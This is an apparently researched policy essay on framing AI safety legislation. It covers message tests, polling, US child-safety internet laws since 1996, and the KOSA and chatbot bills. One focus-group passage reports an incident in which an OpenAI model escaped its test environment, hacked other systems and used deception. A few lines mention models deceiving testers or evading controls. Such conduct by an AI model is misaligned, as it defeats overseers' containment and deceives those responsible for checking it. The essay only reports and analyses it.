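*From catastrophic to concrete* (November 2025), by Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation, which surveys public opinion on AI, and two co-authors, reports a test of 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second and existential risk last. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so a campaigner could have used any of them with less risk of choosing a weak one.

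This method ranks themes against each other, so it can't show whether a low-ranked message would have persuaded people who saw it alone. Participants also didn't have to do anything beyond choosing. The researchers had a stake in the result, because they want rules against catastrophic risk and their paper argues that campaigners should win them by focusing on everyday harms.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well in this test, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, although the researchers suspect that current security worries raised the scores. Laws on catastrophic risk, such as New York's RAISE Act, tend to resemble those messages more than warnings of extinction. The results therefore count more against Soares's view that sponsors should talk about extinction than against the framing used by state legislators who have passed such bills. The test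 did not cover the competition frame, because none of its six themes was China.

In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, released a larger trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index that scored the harms relative to one another, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

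*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab's public funding request on Manifund, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could "use immediately". That gives the Lab a reason to look for clear differences in how well framings perform, but no obvious reason to want framings about extinction to do badly.

The two tests gave similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which came first in the United States and did only moderately well in Britain. That gap may reflect differences between the countries or between the themes tested. The American test had no environmental theme, and the British index had no separate entry for children. The case for a child-safety frame as the way to mobilize voters therefore rests mostly on the American ranking.

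A message that fails to mobilize people may still be harmless. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the researchers Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is among the most careful work on framing, but it is of little help here because all the messages it tested focused on understanding AI and the bias within it. The institute wanted to help advocates who work on AI's social effects, which influenced its choice of subject. The research draws on 8,255 people, 7,867 of whom took part in three survey experiments in 2022 and 2023. Participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or went straight to questions about their understanding of AI and their support for policies to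 prevent harm. Including people who read nothing is an advantage over the American message test, because it can show whether a message changes anyone's views at all.

Its pilot survey of 250 people suggested that people held their views loosely, since 21 percent said their understanding of AI had changed after they read a one-sentence definition of it. Opinions may well have hardened since then, as ChatGPT had been public for only about four months when the last experiment ended.

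### Agreeing with a rule and caring about it

Catastrophic risk does much better in polls on specific policies than in the message tests. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. 84 percent agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone deals with it, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight differently worded questions.

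The Institute favors regulation, as the title of its report suggests, and it recruited respondents from opt-in online panels. People also tend to agree with statements in polls, so the 84 and 86 percent are probably too high. The results are more convincing where the Institute asked respondents to choose between alternatives. For example, 65 percent preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22 percent preferred voluntary review.

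*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) independently supports the basic result. It reports a conjoint experiment from December 2025, in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Proposals that put safety first did 12 percentage points better than those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of choosing government over private control. The preference was strong in the United States, and overall it didn't depend on whether people were on the left or right. Lundgren and Tallberg are academics who also studied six other countries, so they had less reason than the Institute to please one side in Washington. People with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favored safety less strongly than everyone else, which may be relevant because most legislators fit that description.

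These polls are broadly consistent with the message tests, since voters can want an off switch and still not sign a petition about extinction. Legislators rarely suffer politically for ignoring a rule that 84 percent of voters support but few care much about. Only 16 percent of the Institute's respondents, and 20 percent of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI, yet House Republicans had tried to do roughly that a year earlier.

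The survey also comes fairly close to testing one provision under different frames. The Institute asked about three versions of government checks on powerful models, and the table shows the percentage in favor of each.

| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| A formal review process before release | 65 | 64 | 66 |
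| Federal national-security testing | 59 | 56 | 65 |

Support for national-security testing was seven points lower than support for safety testing among Republicans, and 16 points lower among Democrats. This is at most weak evidence that security language doesn't win over Republicans, because the wording differed in other ways too and the survey included only about 340 of them. More Republicans than Democrats supported controlling AI exports to adversaries (72 to 61 percent), but that is a different policy rather than a different way of describing testing.

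The alternative voters are offered can affect their support for a measure at least as much as its description. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was allowing them with safety rules, 38 percent chose the ban, although its wording hadn't changed. A bill's popularity may depend on whether voters think the alternative is a weaker bill, a stronger one or nothing.

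### When the danger becomes real

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction do so badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from other topics and didn't test them on AI. If they are right, better wording won't help much.

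Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions held in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial up or down to show how they felt about what they were hearing. The July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warnings about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

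For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that the July groups had treated as conjecture now seemed plausible. The story is also much closer to misalignment than the usual warnings about bioweapons are.

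The groups were small, and the July and August scripts differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Engagious was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules. But the result fits what advocates of child-safety bills already believe, that one documented case persuades people better than a forecast. The catastrophic-risk frame may simply have lacked a documented case comparable to the Raine case.

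The July groups also supported all six policies Engagious described, including government testing, incident reporting and stronger chip export controls, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. So concern about China didn't always lead people to oppose rules, though politicians often cite it as a reason to oppose them.

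### Advocates rarely change what an issue is about

Most research on framing starts from a famous success. The standard American example is "partial birth abortion", a phrase that changed how people saw a medical procedure. The political scientist James Druckman has warned that "nearly every time scholars look for a framing effect, they tend to find it". A fair estimate of how often reframing works has to include the ordinary issues where no new phrase had that effect.

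In *Washington*, a conference paper from the project behind the book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) asked a random sample of lobbyists what they had most recently been working on. This gave them 98 issues, and they interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials about the arguments on each side. When they went back 18 to 24 months later, the debate had changed on only four issues. On three of those, a new argument had joined the old ones. The fourth, a tax on telephone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War, had a completely new frame. Phone companies wanted to abolish the tax, but then the economy weakened and the discussion turned to the $5 billion a year that the government would lose, a shift that no lobbyist had planned.

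Berry and colleagues give several reasons why reframing is rare. Opponents notice it and fight back. Organizations have already hired staff and gathered evidence for their existing argument, and their coalition partners have to agree to a new one. By the same reasoning, a children's group with years of research on teenagers and social media can't easily start lobbying about AI models that deceive their testers.

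The count covers changes of frame, not the choice a sponsor makes at the start, because most of the 98 issues were already well advanced. A two-year window would also miss slow changes, such as the growing attention to wrongful convictions in the death penalty debate. Policy still changed on 41 percent of the issues over four years, which suggests advocates often win without a new frame.

This is a problem for Tegmark's plan to start with children and widen the rules later. Unless the first law is worded broadly, the plan depends on people changing their minds about what AI law is for, and such changes seem to be rare and slow. This also makes the first choice of frame more important. Jacobson and colleagues found that AI policy was unusually flexible between 2019 and 2022 and less so afterward, so the frames sponsors choose now may last for years.

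The lobbying study is also a problem for strict skeptics. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, reports that the original book found the groups with the most money usually weren't the most likely to win, largely because rich and poor groups ended up on the same side. Business had an advantage on the fairly rare issues that nobody else contested. Leicht fears a similar situation for a frontier safety clause inside a popular children's bill if the children's groups won't fight for it.

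### Why passage rates exaggerate the effect of framing

Outside an experiment, counting how many bills pass under each frame is a misleading way to measure the effect of framing, because sponsors don't choose frames at random. They tend to attach popular frames to provisions that were already easy to pass, and subsystem shopping means deliberately looking for the easiest route. Success that came from the provision's popularity is then mistaken for an effect of the frame.

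A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose legislatures pass 60 percent of bills requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and 10 percent of bills requiring independent audits, regardless of how the bills are framed. Sponsors introduce 100 child-safety bills, 80 on disclosure and 20 on audits, and 100 catastrophic-risk bills, 20 on disclosure and 80 on audits.

| Frame | Disclosure bills passed | Audit bills passed | All bills passed |
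|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| Catastrophic risk | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 20 of 100 |

Child-safety bills pass two and a half times as often as bills with the other frame, even though the frame had no effect on whether they passed. The difference disappears when audits are compared only with audits, because 10 percent of them pass under either frame. It therefore helps to follow the same provision through bills with different frames.

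Such comparisons are fair only if the bills match in what they require, who must comply and how they are enforced. An audit of chatbots for teenagers, for example, may have little in common with an audit of unreleased models. A sponsor may also present an unusually difficult provision as child protection to help it pass, and if the bill still fails, the frame will look weaker than it was. Because AI bills are recent and few, a single governor's veto can change the result of a comparison.

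A researcher could avoid most of these problems by repeating Zelizer's briefings with the same audit bill but three different opening paragraphs, one about children, one about China and one about catastrophe. The researcher could then compare how many cosponsors each version attracted. None of the experiments described here did that, so most of the evidence on which provisions each frame helps pass has to come from real bills.

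## What child-safety laws have carried since 1996

Child safety has the longest legislative record of the three frames because Congress worried about children on the internet long before it worried about Chinese AI or misaligned models. Congress passed the six most important federal statutes by wide margins or inside spending bills that few members wanted to block. Much of the serious opposition came later, in court.

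### An indecency ban and a liability shield

Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, wanted to keep online pornography away from children. Exon later wrote that most people would call the police if someone let a child browse an adult bookstore, and he thought the same thing was happening online every day. In June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add his Communications Decency Act to a large telecommunications bill. Two days later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned of "grave Constitutional questions" in *Constitutional Problems with the Communications Decency Amendment* (1995).

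In the House, Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, preferred to let companies and parents do the filtering. A New York court had just ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave services a reason not to moderate. Cox and Wyden's amendment, the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act, shielded services from liability for most of what users posted and for removing material the services found offensive. The House adopted it 420 to 4, according to Techdirt's *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020).

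The negotiators who merged the two chambers' bills kept both texts. Cox, quoted in Techdirt, says this was because 84 senators had publicly voted against pornography and would have struggled to explain dropping Exon's amendment. If he is right, the framing kept the amendment in the bill after its critics had a good chance to remove it. But Cox is not neutral, since he sponsored the alternative, and he was writing 25 years later.

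The negotiators didn't narrow Exon's text much either. House members first agreed to ban only material "harmful to minors", a fairly limited legal category, but then, by a single vote, went back to banning anything "indecent". The final Act made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly send obscene or indecent messages to anyone under 18 or to display patently offensive material where minors could see it. According to vLex's *Communications Decency Act 110 Stat. 56 (1996)*, Congress never considered these provisions carefully, unlike the rest of the telecommunications law.

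The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued as soon as President Clinton signed the law. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the bans on indecent and patently offensive material. Most websites had no practical way to tell a child from an adult, so the law would have suppressed much speech that adults had a right to read. Exon had already responded to a lower court on this point by arguing that the internet's architecture could change.

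The liability shield survived and is now known as Section 230. How far it counts as a child-safety provision is debatable. Cox (2020) argues that its bipartisan support makes Congress's intent unusually easy to identify. *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* (Kosseff, 2023) finds that the purpose shifted between the House floor and the final negotiations, and again in the sponsors' later statements. The amendment's title included both "Freedom" and "Family", and members could vote for it for either reason.

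### Two children's laws in one spending bill

In October 1998 Congress put two more children's laws into a must-pass spending package. The package funded much of the federal government, so the vote on it is weak evidence of how much support either law had.

The Child Online Protection Act (COPA) was a narrower version of Exon's ban. It applied only to commercial websites and only to material harmful to minors, which it defined as sexual material without serious value for people under 17. Operators risked six months in prison and a $50,000 fine, but had a defense if they had checked ages, for example by asking for a credit card. The drafters had responded to most of the Supreme Court's criticisms in *Reno*, but a federal judge still blocked the law before it took effect. In 2004 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave the block in place, because filtering software on a family's own computer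 seemed less restrictive and possibly more effective. The government finally lost in January 2009, and COPA never took effect.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) has lasted much better, probably because it regulates what companies do with data rather than what they publish. It covers websites and apps aimed at children under 13, and those whose operators actually know a user is under 13. Operators must post a privacy notice, get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information, and keep that information secure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rules and enforces them alongside state attorneys general, but parents can't sue under the law.

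Ed Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat who sponsored the House bill, wanted to protect teenagers up to 16. Online businesses objected, and so did civil-liberties groups, which feared that teenagers would need a parent's permission to look up contraception or abortion. Markey accepted 13 as the best he could get and said years later that he had known it was too young.

More than 25 years later, COPPA's age limit was still 13. This raises doubts about Max Tegmark's plan to start with children and widen the rules afterward, because COPPA had most of what such a plan needs. It was popular, it survived in court, and the FTC and New York used it to collect $170 million from Google over YouTube in 2019. Markey kept trying to extend it to teenagers. Meanwhile, many services adapted to the limit by banning children under 13 in their terms of use. They also avoided finding out who was lying about their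 age, since the strictest duties applied only if they knew.

### Did protecting children stop Congress from protecting adults?

Congress has never passed a general privacy law for adults. COPPA may be one reason, since it satisfied some of the demand for privacy legislation and left supporters of a broader law without their most sympathetic victims. The timing fits this explanation. In June 1998 the FTC asked Congress to protect children's data but wanted to give companies more time to regulate themselves with adults' data, and Congress did roughly that.

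Earlier history suggests the general law would have failed anyway. In 1974 Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina proposed privacy rules for both companies and government, but Congress limited the bill to federal agencies. It then passed separate privacy laws for cable subscribers and video renters. By 1998 Congress was already used to protecting one kind of data at a time, and protecting children's data fit that pattern.

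The campaign for an adult privacy law continued after COPPA. In 2000, a month after the children's rules took effect, the FTC changed its position and asked Congress for general online privacy legislation. A new chairman dropped the request the following year, after George W. Bush became president. The most promising bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but never reached the floor. California's leaders objected that it would override their stronger state law, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. The bill failed even though it included a popular children's provision, a ban on targeted advertising to anyone under 17.

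State laws also suggest that COPPA did not remove the demand for a general privacy law. COPPA protects children in every state, yet California passed a general privacy law in 2018 and well over a dozen states followed. Disputes over preemption and the right to sue explain Congress's failures to pass such a law better than COPPA does. COPPA may still have made the lack of a privacy law for adults easier to tolerate, and this comparison would not detect a small effect.

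### Filters in libraries

Congress used another year-end spending law to pass the Children's Internet Protection Act in December 2000. Schools and libraries that accept certain federal subsidies for internet access must install software that blocks obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and images harmful to minors for people under 17. They choose the software themselves, and a library can switch it off for an adult with a lawful purpose. Schools and libraries must also hold a public hearing and adopt an "internet safety policy". The agencies that pay the subsidies can withhold them from those that break these rules, but violations carry no prison terms.

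The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in 2003, without a majority opinion. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that Congress may attach conditions to federal funding and that an adult could simply ask a librarian to unblock a page. Like COPPA, the law survived because it did not make speech a crime. It also places no requirements on the companies that publish the material.

### FOSTA and its single prosecution

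The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, passed the House by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2 in 2018. Its supporters often spoke of children whom traffickers had sold through Backpage, a classified advertising site, but the law also protects adults. FOSTA amended Section 230 so that states could prosecute websites for promoting prostitution or sex trafficking, and trafficking victims could sue them. It also made it a federal crime to run an online service with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence rises to 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards sex trafficking, and anyone injured by such an aggravated offense can sue for damages.

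The technology industry fought the Senate version until November 2017. The sponsors then clarified that a platform would be liable for assisting, supporting or facilitating trafficking only if it did so knowingly, and the Internet Association, whose members included Google and Facebook, endorsed the bill. As Baumgartner and Jones would expect, opponents of a child-safety bill can rarely attack its purpose, but the industry could still bargain over one word in a definition.

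Three years later, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had charged the new federal crime in one case. No court had ordered restitution for that crime, and the only person to claim damages for it had lost. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was fairly new and that older statutes worked well. Prosecutors had in fact seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law.

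A law can deter people without many prosecutions, and GAO did find that the market had changed. Operators moved their sites overseas after the seizure and the new law, and buyers and sellers scattered to other platforms. This made evidence harder to collect, nearly the opposite of what FOSTA's supporters had promised. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reported that critics said the findings confirmed their warnings that the law would miss its target while harming sex workers and free speech.

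### TAKE IT DOWN

The TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) is the only one of the six that mentions artificial intelligence. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated fakes. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Online platforms must remove such images, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress added these crimes to the section of communications law that Exon had amended in 1996.

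The Senate passed the Take It Down Act unanimously and the House passed it 409 to 2, despite objections from encryption advocates (Privacy Daily, *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns*, 2025). In the House debate, sponsor María Elvira Salazar spoke of girls aged 14 and 15 and urged members to protect children (Congressional Record, 2025). Madeleine Dean described a 20-year-old college student who killed himself after two men extorted money from him. Debbie Dingell said the bill should already have been law. Congress had put it in a year-end package in 2024 but removed it despite near-unanimous support.

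The final text of the TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts email, broadband providers and sites that mainly publish their own material. It protects platforms from claims over images they remove in good faith. It creates no new private right of action, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Up to President Trump's Desk* (2025). In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, the campaign group NCOSE asks Congress to pass a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of deepfakes sue the perpetrators.

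AI developers have almost no duties under the Act. A company that builds an image generator doesn't have to test whether the generator will undress people, or report that it does. The Act makes it a crime to publish the picture and puts the duty to remove it on whoever hosts it. The FTC sent letters warning 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that they appeared to lack a process for removing images from their platforms, but it did not say that the Act prohibited the tools.

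Parts of the removal rule are also uncertain. It refers only to "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal section separately mentions "digital forgeries". A court could therefore conclude that platforms needn't remove AI fakes, although the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains why the definitions also support the opposite reading. Section 230, which Congress enacted in 1996 partly to protect children, could also weaken the rule. The report notes that a platform facing the FTC might invoke Section 230 immunity, since the 2025 law doesn't expressly specify how its removal rule fits with that immunity.

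Early enforcement has moved quickly against individuals and cautiously against platforms. In April 2026 an Ohio man became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, for using more than 100 AI models to make sexual images of women and minors, according to Rep. Salazar's office in *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). A judge later sentenced him to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. That is far above the Act's maximum for a single offense, so other charges probably account for much of the sentence. In June federal authorities seized two domains that hosted hundreds of thousands of deepfakes. The victims included heads of state, athletes and journalists, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital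 Forgeries of Famous Women*.

The platform rules took effect on May 19, 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website and sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. It can seek up to $53,088 per violation. In September it was still advising consumers on *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) and had apparently not yet taken a platform to court. Four months is too short to judge a law, but GAO's count for FOSTA is a reason to check again later.

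### Age checks and design codes in court

After *Reno* and the COPA cases, lawyers generally expected courts to apply strict scrutiny to any law that made adults prove their age before viewing lawful sexual material. But in June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to apply intermediate scrutiny to such a law and uphold it. The Texas law required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors.

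Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to see this material, so a state may check ages, and that the inconvenience to adults is incidental. He said the 1990s laws were different because they had effectively banned speech between adults. The Court also stressed how much the internet had changed since the earlier rulings, roughly as Exon had predicted. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the Court's earlier cases required strict scrutiny, though she thought the Texas law might pass it.

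*Paxton* is of limited use to drafters of AI bills. A state can require age checks for pornography because it has the power to keep pornography from minors. It has no such power over most of what a teenager discusses with a chatbot, such as politics, homework or loneliness.

State design codes, which require companies to build products with children's safety in mind, have fared worse. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code (2022) required companies to assess whether a new online product could harm children and write a plan to reduce the risks before launching it. Few US child-safety laws so closely resemble an AI safety framework. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued. In August 2024, a federal appeals court blocked the assessments because they forced companies to give opinions about which content might harm children. A district judge blocked the entire code in March 2025.

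Rulings after *Paxton* have varied with what each law regulates. In September 2025 the same appeals court let California enforce most of a different law, which stops companies from showing minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent. In November another appeals court let Florida enforce its age limits for social media accounts while the case continued. In December a judge in Texas blocked a law that would have made app stores verify every user's age. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* reported that many state laws on children's online safety had fallen to First Amendment challenges, and that Senate staff were drafting a chatbot bill with those challenges in mind.

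The California ruling should concern anyone hoping to establish AI audits through a children's bill. The court objected to making companies judge harmful content, and a children's bill would require the same kind of judgment. A requirement to check whether a model evades its developer's controls would be easier to defend, but it has no obvious place in such a bill.

Laws that target AI tools directly face similar challenges. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in July 2026. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for Musk or the apps but considers the ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. If he is right, Minnesota's mistake was how it drafted the law, since hardly anyone defends the apps.

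### The tools Congress keeps choosing

Congress has used a few tools in laws framed as child safety, mostly to control what people publish and what children can access. In the table, "a right to sue" means the law lets injured people take a company to court.

| Law | Filtering or takedown | Age limit | Parental consent | Criminal penalties | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act (1996) | Encouraged, through Section 230 | 18 | No | Yes | No |
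| COPPA (1998) | No | 13 | Yes | No | No |
| COPA (1998) | No | 17 | No | Yes | No |
| Children's Internet Protection Act (2000) | Yes | 17 | No | No | No |
| FOSTA (2018) | No | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Yes | None, but longer sentences if the victim is under 18 | No | Yes | No |

Of the eight safety measures, only liability appears in a form that AI safety advocates would recognize, and only in FOSTA. Whistleblower protection, chip controls and government testing have no counterpart in any of the six laws. The other measures have distant relatives:

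- **Safety frameworks.** Libraries and schools must adopt an internet safety policy, but online companies don't have to.
- **Audits.** COPPA lets companies join industry programs that the FTC has approved, and the FTC's rules make those programs review their members every year. Joining is voluntary, and the reviews cover children's data.
- **Incident reporting.** A separate 1998 law makes online services report child pornography that they discover, and Congress added child sex trafficking and enticement in 2024. Companies report crimes by their users, not failures of their own products.
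- **Power to correct a model.** In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a COPPA case by agreeing to delete algorithms it had built with children's data. The FTC's objection was to how the company had obtained the data, and the algorithms could have been perfectly safe.

A regulator could enforce every one of these rules without learning that a model had deceived its developers. That doesn't show that measures to detect deception get dropped when a bill is framed around child safety, since hardly anybody was proposing audits of AI models in 1998 or 2000. The Kids Online Safety Act and the recent chatbot bills are a better test, because their sponsors did ask for audits or a duty of care.

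The child-safety frame has also carried provisions that protect adults. The most important is Section 230, which has supported adult speech online for three decades. It did so by removing liability, one of the eight measures, and Congress took 22 years to restore some of that liability for a single category of harm. Companies can use a popular children's bill to get protection from lawsuits, just as advocates can use one to get safety rules.

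TAKE IT DOWN is a better example for supporters, since its first domain seizures protected adult women. But its sponsors included adults from the start, rather than Congress adding them later to a children's law. States had already been passing laws on intimate images for 12 years, and in 2022 Congress had given victims a federal right to sue people who shared such images. The sponsors argued for the bill largely with stories about teenagers. This worked partly because a fake nude does much the same harm to a woman of 30 as to a girl of 15, so nobody had to explain why the bill covered both. Sponsors would have to explain separately why a bill included a clause about models deceiving their testers.

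## What was cut from child-safety bills between 2022 and 2026

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022, centered on a duty of care. The bill would require social media platforms to take reasonable steps in designing their features to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression and anxiety. Because a duty of care is one of the eight safety measures, KOSA is a better test of the child-safety frame than the laws of the 1990s, whose sponsors proposed nothing similar.

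The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. A House committee approved a narrower version that September, but Speaker Mike Johnson, who had concerns about free speech, never brought it to a vote. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

### The House and Senate versions

In 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a different version of KOSA into a package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The committee approved the package in March by 28 votes to 24, along party lines. Guthrie's version of KOSA replaced the duty of care with a requirement that platforms maintain "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address a list of harms (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*).

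A regulator enforcing the Senate bill's duty of care can ask whether a feature was reasonably safe for children, while the House rule is mainly about whether the company had a reasonable policy. The House bill also covers fewer harms. It includes threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial scams, but leaves out several mental-health harms in the Senate bill. A recommendation system that kept showing dieting videos to a girl with an eating disorder could therefore breach the Senate bill's duty of care and still comply with the House bill.

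In June Guthrie reached a deal with Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, that strengthened the package. States could keep or pass stricter laws, which the March text would have overridden. Platforms would have to protect users they should have known were minors, not only those whose age they knew or willfully disregarded. The deal also added an update to COPPA, the 1998 children's privacy law, that would give teenagers their own privacy rights. Ed Markey had wanted the original law to cover teenagers 28 years earlier.

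The deal didn't restore the duty of care. Pallone defended the deal as "a floor, not the ceiling" because states could still impose a duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

The House passed the KIDS Act on June 29 by 267 votes to 117 under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority. The bill got only 11 votes more than it needed, so Guthrie could hardly have added anything controversial at the last minute. But the two-thirds rule doesn't explain why the bill had no duty of care, because the March text had already left it out and the committee needed only a simple majority.

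On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA, including the duty of care, by voice vote. By then the bill had 75 cosponsors, as chairman Ted Cruz noted in remarks published with the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026).

### Who objected to what

KOSA's sponsors thought the House bill was too weak. Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate" a week before the House passed it, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that the bill would support social media companies' claim that they have no duty to design safe products, and so shield them from the lawsuits they already face. If she is right, the bill could leave injured families worse off than they would be without it.

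Free-speech groups disliked both versions. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the House bill would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet". Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation focused on the new standard for knowing a user's age. The KIDS Act doesn't require most services to check ages, but Mullin expects them to do so anyway, because a company that should have known a user was 15 would be liable for getting it wrong. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Senate bill's duty of care, which he said would let the government treat protected speech as dangerous to minors.

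Guthrie lost the support of KOSA's main sponsors by leaving out the duty of care, and he still did not win over KOSA's civil-liberties critics. He may have had to leave it out to keep House Republicans, whose votes he needed in March.

A third complaint came from the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner organizations. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that they criticized the bills before the Senate committee for protecting only people under 18. They wanted federal AI rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data that cover people of all ages. This is close to accusing child-safety bills of crowding out general ones, although a general AI bill might have failed even without the child-safety bills.

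### Why 91 votes didn't produce a law

Shortly before the recess for the 2026 midterm elections, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which was enough to block the request but not a regular vote. Ending debate takes 60 votes, and KOSA had 75 cosponsors, so Senate leaders could probably have passed the bill by giving it floor time.

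Even then, the House would have remained an obstacle. Members of each chamber were calling the duty of care a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). The White House had offered to back KOSA in exchange for preemption of state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, but the offer hadn't settled the matter. KOSA was apparently no closer to passing at the start of December.

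I think the frame's popularity partly explains the deadlock, which has left parents without a law. Voting against protecting children is politically dangerous, but supporting a different bill that also protects them carries little risk, so hardly anyone has had to cast an embarrassing vote. House members who voted for the KIDS Act can tell parents they acted, and senators can say they are holding out for something better.

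Anton Leicht expected lobbyists to remove the clauses that a popular bill didn't need. KOSA's sponsors have refused to drop the duty of care, and as a result they have not passed a bill so far. Bereaved parents want the duty of care because they believe it would have helped their own children, so a clause on frontier models is unlikely to get the same support.

Even measures that clearly concern children can be cut back. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, wanted to ban social media accounts for anyone under 16. In September the House Energy and Commerce Committee amended her bill to instead require platforms to get a parent's consent before processing data about users under 16. Later that month she introduced a new bill containing the ban, and she was still trying to get an age minimum into any final package.

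### Three Senate bills on chatbots

The bills on AI chatbots moved through committee more easily, partly because they required less. In April, the Judiciary Committee approved Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. It would require companies to verify users' ages, for example with government identification, rather than accept a self-reported birthday. Companies could be fined up to $250,000 per offense if their chatbots engaged minors in sexual content or encouraged self-harm or violence.

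The CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz and three other senators, would require children under 13 to have an account managed by a parent and teenagers to get a parent's consent to open one. Parents could control screen time, notifications and purchases. The bill doesn't require age checks, so a child who lies about being 18 would mostly fall outside it.

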